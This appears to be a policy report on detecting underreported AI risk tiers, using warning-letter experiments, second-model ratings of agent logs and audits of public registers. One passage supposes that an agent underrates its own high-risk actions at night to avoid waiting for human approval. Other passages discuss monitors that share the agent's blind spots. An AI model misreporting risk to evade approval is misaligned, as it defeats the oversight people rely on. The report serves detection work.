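An AI authority could test for underreporting cheaply by sending letters to a random half of 1,000 low-tier providers, warning them of an inspection. If 8% of the warned providers then move a system to the high tier, compared with 2% of the others, the letter caused about 6% of the warned providers to do so. Some of these may have been in the right tier and moved out of fear, which would be a false alarm. The test would also miss providers that honestly believe their wrong tier is right and those confident enough to ignore the warning.

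### Second ratings of agent logs

Inspecting a company's software might take days, but an AI agent's log records every command, so a deployer can have a second model rate them all at low cost. The second model should see each command and its results, but not the agent's rating or explanation, so that its ratings don't depend on the agent's own account of what it was doing.

Computer records can be used to check an agent's risk ratings, much as employers' reports were used to check tax returns in the Danish experiment. An operating system can record which files a command deleted, and network records can show where data went. OpenHands, for example, tells its agent to rate file deletions as high-risk, so a simple script could count the deletions that the agent rated lower. This wouldn't catch actions whose risk depends on context, such as sending a confidential document to a permitted address.

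For those, the second model is useful only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose a log contains 1,000 high-risk actions. The agent recognises 800 of them and the second model 900, and people confirm every action that either one flags. The deployer doesn't know the true total, but can estimate it by multiplying 800 by 900 and dividing by the number that both recognised. The estimate is right if the two make mistakes independently.

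| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised by both | 720 | 780 |
| Recognised by neither | 20 | 80 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 923 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 20 | 3 |

When a second model's mistakes overlap with the agent's, the second model misses more of what the agent missed, and the deployer becomes more confident that little is missing. Using a copy of the same model in a new conversation should reduce the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when models rate their own actions. But the copy will still miss any danger the model doesn't know about. A model from another developer probably shares fewer blind spots, though similar training data could leave some in common.

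People therefore have to check some of the actions that both models rated as low-risk. This takes many checks because dangerous actions are rare. If both models rate a million actions as low-risk and people find no mistakes in a random 300, up to 1% of those ratings, or 10,000, could still be wrong. Lowering that bound to 100 would take about 30,000 checks. People would use their time better by checking more of the commands that can delete, publish or pay for something, as long as the deployer weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

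The deployer can also use logs to check whether the agent underrates actions to avoid waiting for approval. It could compare how often the agent rates high-risk actions too low at night, when nobody answers approval requests, and during the day. Since night-time tasks may be different, the deployer could repeat the comparison with the same agent in a setting where its ratings don't affect approval. If underrating increases at night only where a low rating avoids a wait, the wait is the likely cause.

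### What public registers would need

The EU database will be the broadest register of self-assigned tiers. The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* describes it as open to the public except for some security-related systems. The site is still labeled "POC", presumably for "proof of concept". Public bodies that use high-risk systems will also have to register that use.

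It isn't entirely clear when registration becomes compulsory. The 2026 amendments (published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) postpone the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the duty to register is in a later section. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* says that registration appears to have moved to the second half of 2027, but that companies might still have had to register high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The uncertainty probably matters less for exempt systems, because the exemption doesn't apply until December 2027.

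US federal agencies already publish inventories of their AI uses, which suit random audits because they include low-tier uses as well as high-impact ones. An auditor could examine a random sample of 100 low-tier uses and, separately, every use that an agency presumed was high-impact but then determined was not. The audit would still miss uses that agencies failed to list.

Both registers lack information that the tests above would need.

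| Information | Test that needs it | EU entries for exempt systems | US federal inventories |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifier that survives a change of name | Timing tests | A trade name and reference | Not consistent between years |
| The date and reason for each tier change | Timing tests | Not among the required fields | Mostly found by comparing versions, often without a reason |
| The grounds for the low tier | Blind relabelling | The condition claimed, but no longer a summary of the reasons | A summary, if the agency first presumed the use was high-impact |
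| Whether the system scores, ranks or filters people | Blind relabelling and random audits | Only if the provider's description mentions it | Only if the agency's description mentions it |
| Systems judged to be outside the high-risk areas | Random audits | No | Yes, in principle |

A permanent identifier for each system would be cheap and would let researchers follow systems that change their names, which Brookings couldn't do reliably with the federal inventories. Registers should also keep old versions of each entry, so that researchers can see when a system's description changed from "ranks applicants" to "organises applications".

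Few registers contain the numbers needed for a density test. New York State's register of large AI developers won't include their training compute. Online platforms in the EU publish their user numbers, but few are near the threshold for the strictest tier. Developers may have good commercial reasons to keep exact compute figures private, but they could report them confidentially to an authority, which could run the test and publish only the result.

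New York City has no list of employers that decided its hiring law doesn't cover them. The city could create one by collecting a one-line declaration from each employer that uses screening software. It could then ask a random sample of employers on the list to show how they use their software.
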